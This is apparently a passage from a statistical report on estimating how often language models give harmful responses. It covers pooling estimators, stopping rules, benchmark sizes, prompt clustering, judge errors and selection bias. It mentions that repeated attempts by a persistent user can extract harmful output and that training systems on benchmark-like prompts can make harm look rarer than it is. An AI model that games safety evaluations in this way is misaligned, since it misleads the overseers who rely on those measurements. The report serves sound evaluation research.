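| Pooled, no covariate | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Corrected, no slope | 0.106 | 0.105 | 0.074 |
| Corrected, tuned slope | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Corrected and smoothed | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
| Corrected and smoothed, with taxonomy | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

The best method reduced the error by more than a quarter. Without a slope, the two weak covariates increased it by almost 30 per cent. Historical difficulty had an overall correlation of 0.61 with the outcomes, which should reduce the error by about a fifth, but correcting with it reduced the error by only a tenth. This is probably because part of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between task types, which do not help to estimate the accuracy within one type.

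Pooling without a covariate reduced the error by only 2 per cent, from 0.0819 to 0.0804. This fits the earlier savings formula, p(1−p)/σ², which gives only about 3 borrowed items for an accuracy of 70 per cent and a spread of 25 percentage points, compared with 119 in the twelve-category example. Pooling alone can still be useful for harm rates. In the twelve-category example, with 27 items per category and a known mean and spread, it would more than halve the average error, although each estimate would consist mostly of the shared mean.

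The two single-model covariates had almost the same correlation with phi-4's individual answers, 0.31 and 0.33, but the general model was much better at predicting which task types would be hard for phi-4. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading for whole benchmarks. The taxonomy corrected most of this. Two automated harm judges could likewise agree with human reviewers equally often but differ in how useful they are for smoothing. A judge whose errors are spread evenly across categories will be more useful than one whose errors are mostly in one category.

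The 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy between 93 and 95 per cent of the time. This average excludes task types whose labels all agreed in a sample, because their estimated variance was zero and Kawano and colleagues dropped them from the results for that sample. They dropped fewer than one of the 34 types on average. With 27 items per category, about a quarter of categories would have no harmful responses at a harm rate of 5 per cent, and about three quarters would have none at 1 per cent. The experiment provides no evidence about how well the method handles these categories, which are the most relevant to rare harms.

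### User ratings and the choice of method

The second test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people talked to 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the 68,371 rated responses as traffic from a single service and estimated average satisfaction in 63 groups, one for each combination of model and conversation type. They again revealed a tenth of the ratings, about 108 per group.

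One covariate came from a small language model, gpt-5-nano, which read each conversation and predicted the user's rating. Scoring the whole dataset cost about six dollars. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with the group averages. The researchers also used the length of the response, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user had preferred it to the alternatives. Direct estimates had an error of 2.51 points, and the other methods did better:

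| Method | Error with judge only | Error with judge and other covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, tuned slope | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Corrected and smoothed | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Corrected and smoothed, with taxonomy | 1.94 | 1.72 |

Adding the other covariates to the smoothed estimates produced the largest improvement. However, one of those covariates is a human judgement: whether the user preferred the response, which the dataset records for every response. Users gave the responses they preferred 81.7 points on average and the rest 54.1. An evaluator of harm rates will rarely have such a direct signal for responses that nobody has reviewed.

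The taxonomy helped when the judge was the only covariate and hurt when the others were available. An evaluator therefore has to choose a method for each dataset, and does not know the true errors. Kawano and colleagues developed a validation score for this purpose, which needs only the labelled sample:

1. Split each group's labels at random into five parts.
2. Fit each candidate method to four parts and compare its estimates with the direct estimates from the fifth. Repeat for each part and average the squared differences.
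3. Subtract the noise that comes from splitting the labels.
4. Correct for the sampling error that all five parts share.

The last step is needed because all the parts come from one sample. If the sample contains unusually many satisfied users, so will most of the parts, and a method that reproduces this error will look accurate. After step 3, the score still has a bias of d(1 − 2ρ), where d is the variance of the direct estimate and ρ is the covariance between the direct estimate and the candidate method's estimate, divided by d. For the direct estimate, ρ is 1, so its squared error would appear too small by d. For a method that ignores the labels, ρ is 0, so its squared error would appear too large by d. Both d and ρ can be estimated from the sample, so the last step can remove this bias.

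In the worked example, the score ranked all seven candidates correctly by true error. The next table compares it with three alternatives across 100 samples. One is the uncorrected version, which stops after step 2. The other two split the labelling budget between separate samples for fitting and checking.

| Validation method | True error of chosen method | Reported error / true error |
|---|---|---|
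| New score | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Uncorrected cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, 50/50 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, 80/20 | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Uncorrected cross-validation chose equally good methods, so an evaluator who only wants to pick one does not need the new score. The new score improves the reported error, which the evaluator can use to judge whether the estimates are good enough to publish. The reported error can still be inaccurate in a single case. In the worked example, it was 1.09 points for the chosen method, whose true error averaged 1.53.

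The score would be less reliable for rare harms. In a category with 40 items and a harm rate of 5 per cent, each of the five parts has 8 items, and two thirds of the parts would contain no harmful response. The score also averages over groups, so a method can get the best score even if its estimate for one group is badly wrong. Kawano and colleagues suggest that smoothing may be even more useful for monitoring rare outcomes, but they did not test this. They mention that Pinterest, when estimating how common policy-violating content is, handles rare violations by using larger samples and combining several weeks of data.

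### Converting errors into items

Evaluators pay for labels, so the improvements are easier to judge as numbers of labels. The error of a direct estimate shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To match a method with a smaller error, direct estimation therefore needs more labels by a factor of:

(direct error / error of the other method)²

For phi-4, (0.0819/0.0594)² is 1.9, which suggests that direct estimates would need 1.9 times as many labels to match the best method. This ratio is slightly too high because each category has a finite number of questions, N. The variance of a direct estimate from n labels is proportional to 1/n − 1/N, which falls to zero when every question is labelled, so direct estimates improve faster than the simple formula assumes. The last column of the table allows for this.

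| Test | Method | Simple factor | Factor for a finite set |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | Pooled, no covariate | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| phi-4 | Corrected with historical difficulty | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| phi-4 | Full method, mathematics model | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| phi-4 | Full method, historical difficulty | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| PRISM | Full method, judge only | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| PRISM | Smoothed, judge and other covariates | 2.69 | 2.30 |

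Direct estimates in the phi-4 test confirm the adjustment. With twice the labels, their error was 0.0555, already below the best method's 0.0594.

The factor also depends on the budget. When Kawano and colleagues revealed 20 or 30 per cent of phi-4's outcomes, the adjusted factor for the best method fell to 1.4 and 1.3. The absolute gain stayed between 20 and 25 labels per task type for all three budgets, roughly as the savings formula predicts. Although pooling replaced half of the items in a test with 27, an evaluator who plans for 500 per category should therefore not expect it to replace half of them.

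The results of Fogliato and colleagues can be converted into equivalent numbers of labels in the same way. A 30 per cent reduction in mean squared error is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels, while the increase in error on the BIG-bench generation tasks is equivalent to discarding more than a third of the labels.

These factors describe the average category, and pooling can increase the error for unusual ones. The factors also don't account for the data that the covariate requires. Historical difficulty was available only because thousands of models had already answered the same questions, and a new set of harm prompts has no such history. A smaller average error also does not guarantee that any particular category meets a CV ceiling.

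### Stopping when the estimate is precise

All of the experiments so far fix the number of labels in advance. Another option is to keep testing until the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026, UK AI Security Institute) describes optstop, a tool that does this. It fits a model with partial pooling across prompts during the test, and stops testing a group of prompts when the 97 per cent interval for the group's average score is narrower than a chosen width. It can also stop when more data no longer make the interval much narrower.

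The tool complements HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluation results after testing. HiBayES fits hierarchical Bayesian models to nested results, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subject areas, and pools information across the levels. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, point out that HiBayES does not explicitly model how often users make each kind of request. An evaluator who wants a harm rate for real traffic would have to weight the results by those frequencies.

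Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 prompts that the models answered ten times. All the planned trials ran, so the estimate at the stopping point could be compared with the final one. The chosen width was 5 percentage points. Stopping early would have saved 57 to 97 per cent of the trials, and the early estimates differed from the final ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

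Most of these savings are on repeats and not on prompts:

| Type of score | Trials saved | Prompts run, out of about 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 59–84% | All |
| Rubric from 0 to 10 | 57–92% | 152 to 200 |
| Continuous | 93–97% | 54 to 142 |

Harm rates usually come from yes-or-no labels, and the tool ran every prompt in all three settings that used them. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 5 per cent of difficult mathematics problems correctly, a rate similar to a typical harm rate. The test stopped after 318 of 2,000 trials, an average of 1.6 runs per prompt, so an evaluator who had planned to run each prompt once would have saved no runs. The tool did use fewer prompts with continuous scores, but those scores measured writing quality rather than harm.

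Repeats are also a poor substitute for new prompts. If repeated answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of one prompt carry as much information about the wider population of prompts as 1.8 different prompts. The interval in optstop does not reflect this, because it describes only the prompts in the test.

The same paper illustrates the problem with a simulation that drew prompts from a larger population. Intervals with a stated probability of 94 per cent contained the population's rate only about 80 per cent of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and to the indirect way the model estimates the population's rate. However, differences between prompts added as much variance in this simulation as differences between repeats. A simple calculation shows that an interval that ignored the differences between prompts would contain the population's rate 82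 per cent of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the gap. The intervals may be adequate for a fixed prompt set, but an evaluator should widen them for a broader target population.

A fixed width limit is also too lenient for rare harms, as noted earlier for publication rules. A 97 per cent interval 5 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.15 points, which gives a CV of 23 per cent at a harm rate of 5 per cent but 115 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. When the estimated rate is below 1 per cent, the tool therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 point.

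None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, so Pilditch tested it on simulated data with a nominal rate of 1 per cent and an actual rate of 0.65 per cent. Without the rule, the test stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7 per cent, about four times the actual rate. With the rule, it ran for 910 trials and estimated 0.8 per cent. However, the simulation applied the rule to estimated rates below 10 per cent. The default limit is 1 per cent, so with an early estimate of 2.7 per cent the rule might not have started in time. An evaluator of rare harms should raise the limit, and should record harmful responses as 1 and harmless ones as 0, because the rule does not apply to rates close to 100 per cent.

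## Audits of existing harm prompt sets

At a harm rate of 5 per cent, a category needs about 475 prompts of its own to meet a 20 per cent CV ceiling. Most published harm benchmarks have fewer prompts per category than that, and the prompts often carry less information than one would expect from their number.

### Prompts per category

AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons, is one of the larger sets. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. Three contractors wrote the prompts, and MLCommons randomly drew the official test set and an equally large practice set from that pool. A category's score is the percentage of responses that an automated evaluator classifies as violating.

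A category with 1,000 prompts meets the 20 per cent ceiling on the CV if its harm rate is at least 2.4 per cent. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires a rate of 0.1 per cent or less, which allows at most one violating response per category. Estimating a rate of 0.1 per cent with a CV of 20 per cent would take 24,975 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a system whose true rate is 0.3 per cent would earn the grade in that category about one time in five. A system at exactly 0.1 per cent would miss it about one time in four. The overall grade uses all 12,000 prompts, but at a rate of 0.1 per cent its CV would still be 29 per cent.

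The other grades compare a system's rate with a reference system's, and "Good" covers ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose both systems have a true rate of 1 per cent in some category. If their sampling errors were independent, chance alone would put the ratio outside that range about 29 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because both systems answer the same prompts.

Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the evaluator, and variation in a system's responses to the same prompt. They calculate an error band only for the evaluator's mistakes, which they believe are the largest source, and warn that this band can span several grades.

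HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, is much smaller. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran six models on its 400 standard requests. The first two columns of figures below come from that study, with harm rates averaged over the models and twelve versions of the judge's instructions. The last two columns show the CV for a single model with that harm rate and the number of prompts needed.

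| HarmBench category | Prompts | Average harm rate | CV | Prompts for a CV of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 22% | 118 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 29% | 142 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 44% | 318 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 55% | 430 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 66% | 711 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 237% | 3,100 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | undefined | no finite number |

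The copyright category comes close to the ceiling, but the chemical and biological category has about an eighth of the prompts it needs. For harassment, 25 harmless responses from one model would only show that its rate of harmful responses is below about 11 per cent.

A set from Microsoft does better. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) uses 1,250 prompts and responses from GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, all labelled by human reviewers. Of 189 sexual prompts, 47 drew a harmful sexual response, which gives the harm rate a CV of 13 per cent. The CV was just under 20 per cent for hate (24 of 329), 22 per cent for violence (19 of 230) and 27 per cent for self-harm (12 of 106). Microsoft had switched off its content filters, which probably lowered the CVs by raising the harm rates.

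*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also reports that 27.0 per cent used *convenience sampling*, which means taking items from datasets that are easy to obtain. The total may be higher, because another passage counts 12.3 per cent that used only this method and "another 27.0%" that used it in part. Only 17.1 per cent selected at least some items at random. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, and its percentages are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the papers that two of them read.

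### The evidence in a clean result

In September 2026 OpenAI revised the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much an evaluator can conclude when a category produces no harmful responses. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that stands to gain from demand for more testing, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to check.

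Kaur compares two hypotheses: the harm rate is either an elevated value p or an acceptable value rp, where r is usually one half. After n clean responses, the odds of the elevated rate are multiplied by:

Λ = ((1−p)/(1−rp))ⁿ

AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If all the responses are clean, the odds of a 1 per cent harm rate against a 0.5 per cent one fall by a factor of 14, but the odds of 0.1 per cent against 0.05 per cent fall by a factor of only 1.3. The table shows how many clean responses are needed to reduce the odds by a given factor when r is one half.

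| Elevated rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The factor by which a clean result must lower the odds that a system is unsafe depends on the starting odds and on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for harms with rates around 1 per cent and far too small for rare ones. If 100,000 prompts is the practical limit, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms with rates below about 0.0014 per cent.

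A system is likely to give no harmful responses in the test only if its true rate of harmful responses is far below the acceptable rate. A system at the acceptable rate of 0.5 per cent would give no harmful responses to 458 prompts only 10 per cent of the time. For such systems, the evaluator has to estimate the rate, which takes more prompts.

Kaur also finds that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response if the elevated rate is above 0.13 per cent. Above about 0.27 per cent, even a single harmful response favours the acceptable rate, because more than one would be expected at the elevated rate. For rarer harms, a single harmful response is the stronger evidence, and at an elevated rate of 0.01 per cent it carries about 26 times as much evidence as a clean result.

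The same formula applies to testers who adapt their prompts as they go. Suppose a campaign would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 per cent of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 9, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at an elevated rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign would instead succeed 85 per cent of the time against a safe system, five failures would provide less evidence than that single failure. These success rates are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure them on reference systems. The evaluator must also count each campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each prompt depends on the previous responses.

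### Eight suites and their distance from ordinary chat

Kaur then audits eight evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. The audit assumes the same harm rates for all of them, so only their size affects the results. The table shows four of the suites. Its CV ceiling column and some values in its last column are calculated from the suites' sizes.

| Suite | Prompts | Lowest rate with a CV of 20% | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result at a true rate of 0.1% |
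|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 9.1% | 14.9% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 5.9% | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 4.6% | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 1.2% | 59.3% | 12% |

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' prompts as separate samples, but an evaluator would normally give both models the same prompts. A paired comparison could need fewer prompts.

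Kaur acknowledges that the suites measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a system refuses too much, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, so neither gives a harm rate. The audit is best read as a comparison of sizes, and it is too favourable for a report by category because it counts the prompts in whole suites. The SafetyBench version in the table has 300 questions in each of seven categories. At a harm rate of 1 per cent, a test would find no harmful responses 37 per cent of the time in HarmBench's largest category, which has 100 prompts, and 80 per cent of the time in its smallest, which has 22.

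Kaur also measured how closely benchmark prompts resemble ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from real chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. One similarity measure used word frequencies and the other used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and less than 0.06 with the chat messages. Two distance measures also separated the benchmarks from the chat messages, but they put AdvBench and HarmBench about as far from each other as from the chat messages.

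Such a gap is expected because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. Even a random sample of real requests about fraud would be more uniform than general chat and quite different from it. The measurement therefore shows, as Kaur says, that these benchmarks do not represent ordinary traffic, but it does not show how well they represent real harmful requests. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to measure this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

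### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these calculations assume independent prompts, but authors often write a few templates and fill them in many ways. If a system refuses one version of a template, it will probably refuse the others too, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt. The loss is the same as when a survey interviews several members of one household, and for groups of m similar prompts the design effect is:

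design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same group. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

Suppose an evaluator writes 48 templates for a category, with ten versions of each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 480 prompts give about as much information as 253 independent ones. At a harm rate of 5 per cent, the CV is 27 per cent instead of just under 20. To meet the ceiling with ten versions per template, the evaluator would need about 90 templates. Adding versions of the original 48 would raise the effective sample size only slowly, and never above 48/ρ, which is 480 here. With ρ at 0.3, the limit would be 160.

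Similar prompts also make a clean result more likely at any given harm rate. To calculate an upper bound, Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation, such as the beta-binomial, because the exact formulas require a whole number of independent trials. Developers rarely publish the data for this calculation. Kaur's preliminary review of nine reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025 found only one harm result with an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none with information about correlation.

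When nobody has recorded the templates, software can look for groups of similar prompts. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used embeddings to do this and found some clustering in all 15 benchmarks or subsets they examined. On a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and 1 means strongly clustered, three parts of HarmBench scored 0.61 to 0.66. Four sets of attacks from Garak, a security testing tool, scored 0.73 to 0.88. Their hierarchical model then estimates a success rate in four steps:

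1. Draw a number of clusters from a prior, and divide the prompts into that many groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
2. Estimate one success rate for each cluster, assuming that all its prompts share it.
3. Average the cluster rates, giving each cluster equal weight.
4. Repeat with other numbers of clusters, and give more weight to those that make the observed results more probable.

They tested the model on the four Garak sets with two small language models, which each answered every prompt 25 times. Its predictions had a mean absolute error 4 to 73 per cent lower than those of methods that ignore clusters. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6, so 475 prompts could be equivalent to between 85 and 365 independent ones. This measure is pessimistic because it counts each cluster as a single prompt.

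Weighting clusters equally also changes what the rate describes. For one model and one set of attacks, the estimated success rate fell from 31 to 26 per cent, mainly because large clusters no longer counted for more than small ones. The 31 per cent figure is the right one for an evaluator whose target population is the fixed prompt set. The 95 per cent interval for the 26 per cent figure ran from 24 to 28 per cent, compared with 22 to 40 per cent for the simple method. Like the interval in optstop, it applies only to the prompts in the set, so it is probably too narrow for a broader target population.

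### More prompts or more responses

An evaluator can also enlarge a test by running each prompt several times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

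Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts received more than one label. With only two labels, the average was 11 per cent if partial compliance counted as safe and 18 per cent if it counted as harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label for 92.5 per cent of prompts. At temperature zero, where output is nearly deterministic, this rose to 98.7 per cent. Larsen therefore recommends at least three responses per prompt at higher temperatures.

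This advice suits an evaluator who wants to classify individual prompts. Estimating a harm rate does not require it, because one response per prompt already gives the right average. A prompt that elicits harm half the time counts as harmful in half of all tests. Precision depends on the design effect, where m is now the number of responses per prompt. With a harm rate of 5 per cent, running 600 prompts once gives a CV of 18 per cent. Running 200 prompts three times also produces 600 responses, but if responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.7, these are equivalent to 250 independent items and give a CV of 28 per cent. The correlation is likely to be high, since most of Larsen's prompts received the same label all 20 times.

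Repeating prompts is useful when the prompt set is fixed or new prompts are expensive to write. It also shows what a persistent user could obtain. Larsen estimated that, for prompts a model fully complied with at least once, a user would need a median of two attempts to get a harmful response. The rate per response therefore understates the risk from someone who keeps trying.

A report should state whether its rate counts prompts or responses. Kaur discusses the 2023 model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and flagged four prompts. The flagged prompts are 1.2 per cent of the total, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. The rate per response is unknown because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would give a misleadingly low 0.24 per cent.

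### Errors in scoring

More prompts reduce sampling error but do not correct a judge that applies the wrong standard. Zhang tested one judge model with twelve versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. The measured harm rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or the framing of the judge's role moved the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. By comparison, with 400 prompts and a rate of about 25 per cent, the standard deviation from sampling is 2.2 points.

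The effect was uneven. The rate for GPT-4.1 moved by only 2.1 points. The rate for copyright, which makes up a quarter of the prompts, moved by 39.6 points, and no other category moved by more than 5.4. A small shift can still matter for a rare harm. The rate for the chemical and biological category averaged 5.5 per cent but moved by 4.3 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which instructions were most accurate.

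Hu and colleagues, who did have human labels, used two language models to grade the 1,250 responses for each of four kinds of harm, a total of 5,000 decisions. Their published figures imply that people marked 2.9 per cent of these as harmful, GPT-5 marked 6.1 per cent and DeepSeek V3.1 about 2.4 per cent. DeepSeek's total was fairly close to the human one only because its errors partly cancelled out. It missed about two thirds of the harmful cases, and more than half of its flags were false alarms.

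The expected result of a test with an imperfect judge is:

measured rate = ps + (1 − p)f

where p is the true harm rate, s is the share of harmful responses the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones it flags. If p is 1 per cent, s is 80 per cent and f is 2 per cent, the measured rate is 2.8 per cent. With 10,000 items, its CV would be about 6 per cent, well within the ceiling, although the estimate is nearly three times the true rate. Additional items only bring the result closer to 2.8 per cent.

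False alarms matter most when harm is rare, because almost all responses are then harmless. A perfectly safe system could be expected to earn AILuminate's "Excellent" grade only if the evaluator wrongly flagged at most one harmless response in 1,000. Ghosh and colleagues designed their evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms as a result. They point out that the reference system's score has the same bias, which largely protects the relative grades. The bias still affects the "Excellent" grade, which depends on the absolute rate.

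Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, describes a similar limit for tests in which judges score the quality of responses. The analysis divides the error in comparing systems into parts, which in simplified form are:

error variance = A/items + B/judges + C/(items × judges)

B measures how much judges disagree about particular systems. Adding items does not reduce B, so with a single judge it stays at its full value. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, Anand calculated that a single judge could not reach the usual reliability threshold of 0.8 with any number of items, while five judges could. Having the judge choose between two responses instead of scoring each one almost removed the problem. These figures come from quality scores and may not carry over to harm rates, but B applies whenever judges differ in how they treat particular systems.

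Adding judges does not help if they all make the same mistake. If human labels are reliable, an evaluator can correct a shared mistake by having people review a random sample of responses and applying the correction from the previous section. Once the judge has scored a large set, the precision of the corrected rate depends mainly on how many responses people review, so running another 10,000 prompts without more human labels would add little precision.

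## When prompts were chosen and not drawn at random

The sample sizes so far apply only if the evaluator drew the prompts at random from the target population. Few harm benchmarks meet this condition, and a tester who is looking for failures will collect more harm-eliciting prompts than a random draw would. Suppose the true harm rate is 5 per cent and a harm-eliciting prompt is twice as likely as any other to enter the test set. For every 100 prompts in the population, the 5 that elicit harm then count double, so the expected harm rate in the test set is 10/105, or 9.5 per cent, however many prompts the set contains.

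The biased rate is also easier to publish because it needs fewer items to meet the precision ceiling. A 20 per cent ceiling requires 25(1−p)/p items, which is 25 divided by the odds of harm, so doubling the odds halves the requirement from 475 items to about 238. If the same selection affects all twelve categories, the requirement with partial pooling falls from 356 items to about 172. The table shows what an evaluator would report for one category without pooling.

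| Items | CV | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 238 | 20% | 5.8% to 13.3% | 32% |
| 475 | 14% | 6.9% to 12.2% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 8.9% to 10.1% | 0% |

Selection can also lower the measured rate. If a developer has trained the system to refuse prompts like those in a public benchmark, the benchmark may under-represent the prompts that still elicit harm. If those prompts are half as likely as others to be in the set, a true rate of 5 per cent appears as 2.6 per cent, and the category needs 950 items to meet the ceiling.

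### The effective size of a selected sample

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random. For a harm rate it becomes:

measured rate − true rate = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × √(p(1−p))

Here f is the share of the target population that is in the sample. The correlation ρ is taken over the whole population, between being in the sample (1 or 0) and eliciting harm (1 or 0). The formula follows in three steps:

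1. The measured rate is the population average of inclusion × harm, divided by f.
2. Subtracting the true rate leaves the covariance between inclusion and harm, divided by f.
3. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, √(f(1−f)) and √(p(1−p)).

This assumes only that the scores are correct. In a simple random sample from N prompts, ρ is zero on average and its typical size is about 1/√N, so it shrinks as the population grows. This is why a survey of a large country needs no more people than a survey of a small one. With any other kind of selection, ρ may not shrink as N grows. If it doesn't, the error grows with √N relative to the error of a random sample.

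Meng then asks how large a random sample would have the same mean squared error. This effective sample size is approximately:

f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Suppose an evaluator picks 500 prompts, in the biased way described above, from a log of 100,000 fraud prompts with a harm rate of 5 per cent. The error of 4.5 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of only 0.015, but the formula gives an effective sample size of 23. Including ordinary sampling error reduces it to about 21. Picking 5,000 prompts in the same way would raise it only to 23.

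The evaluator cannot estimate ρ from the test alone, because every prompt in the sample has the same value for inclusion, and needs the true rate from another source. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used official counts of Covid-19 vaccinations as that source. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week had an effective sample size below 10 in April 2021, and in May it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A panel recruited from a random sample of addresses had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

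Two of their results are especially relevant to a table of harm rates. The Facebook survey was also wrong for individual states, and in March its ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one (a rank correlation of 0.31, which rose to 0.78 in May). Its estimates of change over time were no more reliable than its estimates for a single date, because the bias grew during the vaccination campaign. Similarly, when a developer compares two versions of a system on the same chosen prompts, the bias will not cancel if the new version improved more on those prompts than on others.

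*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this study, defends the Facebook survey. It points out that researchers designed the survey to detect local trends quickly, and argues that for tasks such as allocating resources between regions, the survey's effective sample size is in the thousands or tens of thousands per week. It also notes that Meng's formula leaves out errors other than sampling bias. The reply is right that a sample can be poor for one purpose and good for another. Chosen prompts may likewise be good enough to show that a new version is much worse at refusing requests about weapons, even if their harm rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

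Kawano and colleagues show the same problem with ratings of language models. They drew biased samples from PRISM, the collection of rated responses they also used to test their estimators. A response the user had rejected was about twice as likely to be sampled as one the user had preferred. This bias matches that of a typical online opt-in survey panel, but at a budget of 5 per cent the correlation between inclusion and rating was only about 0.03. When they analysed the samples as if they were random, the estimates stayed biased as the budget grew, and the coverage of the 95 per cent intervals fell well below 95 per cent.

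The published figures imply that average satisfaction was estimated 3 to 4 points too low on the 100-point scale. With a bias of 3.7 points and the errors reported for random samples, an interval would contain the true value about two thirds of the time at a 10 per cent budget and about two fifths of the time at 20 per cent.

An automated judge does not remove the bias from non-random selection, because the correction in prediction-powered inference is also biased if the labelled sample is not random. In PRISM, users rated their preferred responses about 28 points higher than the others, while the judge scored them only about 5 points higher. The correction would therefore remove roughly a fifth of the bias.

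### Pooling biased estimates

Partial pooling cannot remove a bias that all categories share. If every direct estimate z is too high by an amount B, then so is the mean μ that the model estimates from them, and the pooled estimate becomes:

γ(z + B) + (1 − γ)(μ + B) = γz + (1 − γ)μ + B

The full bias remains whatever the weight γ. The posterior CV does not increase to reflect it, and usually falls if B is positive, because the estimated rate is higher.

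Pooling does help with biases that differ between categories, but only up to a point. Suppose the biases average zero, have a standard deviation σ_b and are unrelated to the true rates. A direct estimate then varies around the true rate with variance d + σ_b², where d is the sampling variance as before. Putting this into the Fay–Herriot formula gives:

1/V = 1/(d + σ_b²) + 1/σ²

More items reduce d but leave σ_b unchanged. With unlimited items d is zero, and the error variance reaches its minimum:

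V = σ²σ_b²/(σ² + σ_b²)

In the twelve-category example, σ is 2 percentage points. If σ_b is also 2 points, the minimum variance is 4 × 4/8 = 2, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A category with a 5 per cent rate therefore cannot have a CV below about 28 per cent, however many items the evaluator runs.

| Spread of biases σ_b (points) | Lowest possible CV | Items needed for a CV of 20% |
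|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 356 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 439 |
| 1 | 18% | 1,425 |
| 2 | 28% | no finite number |
| 3 | 33% | no finite number |

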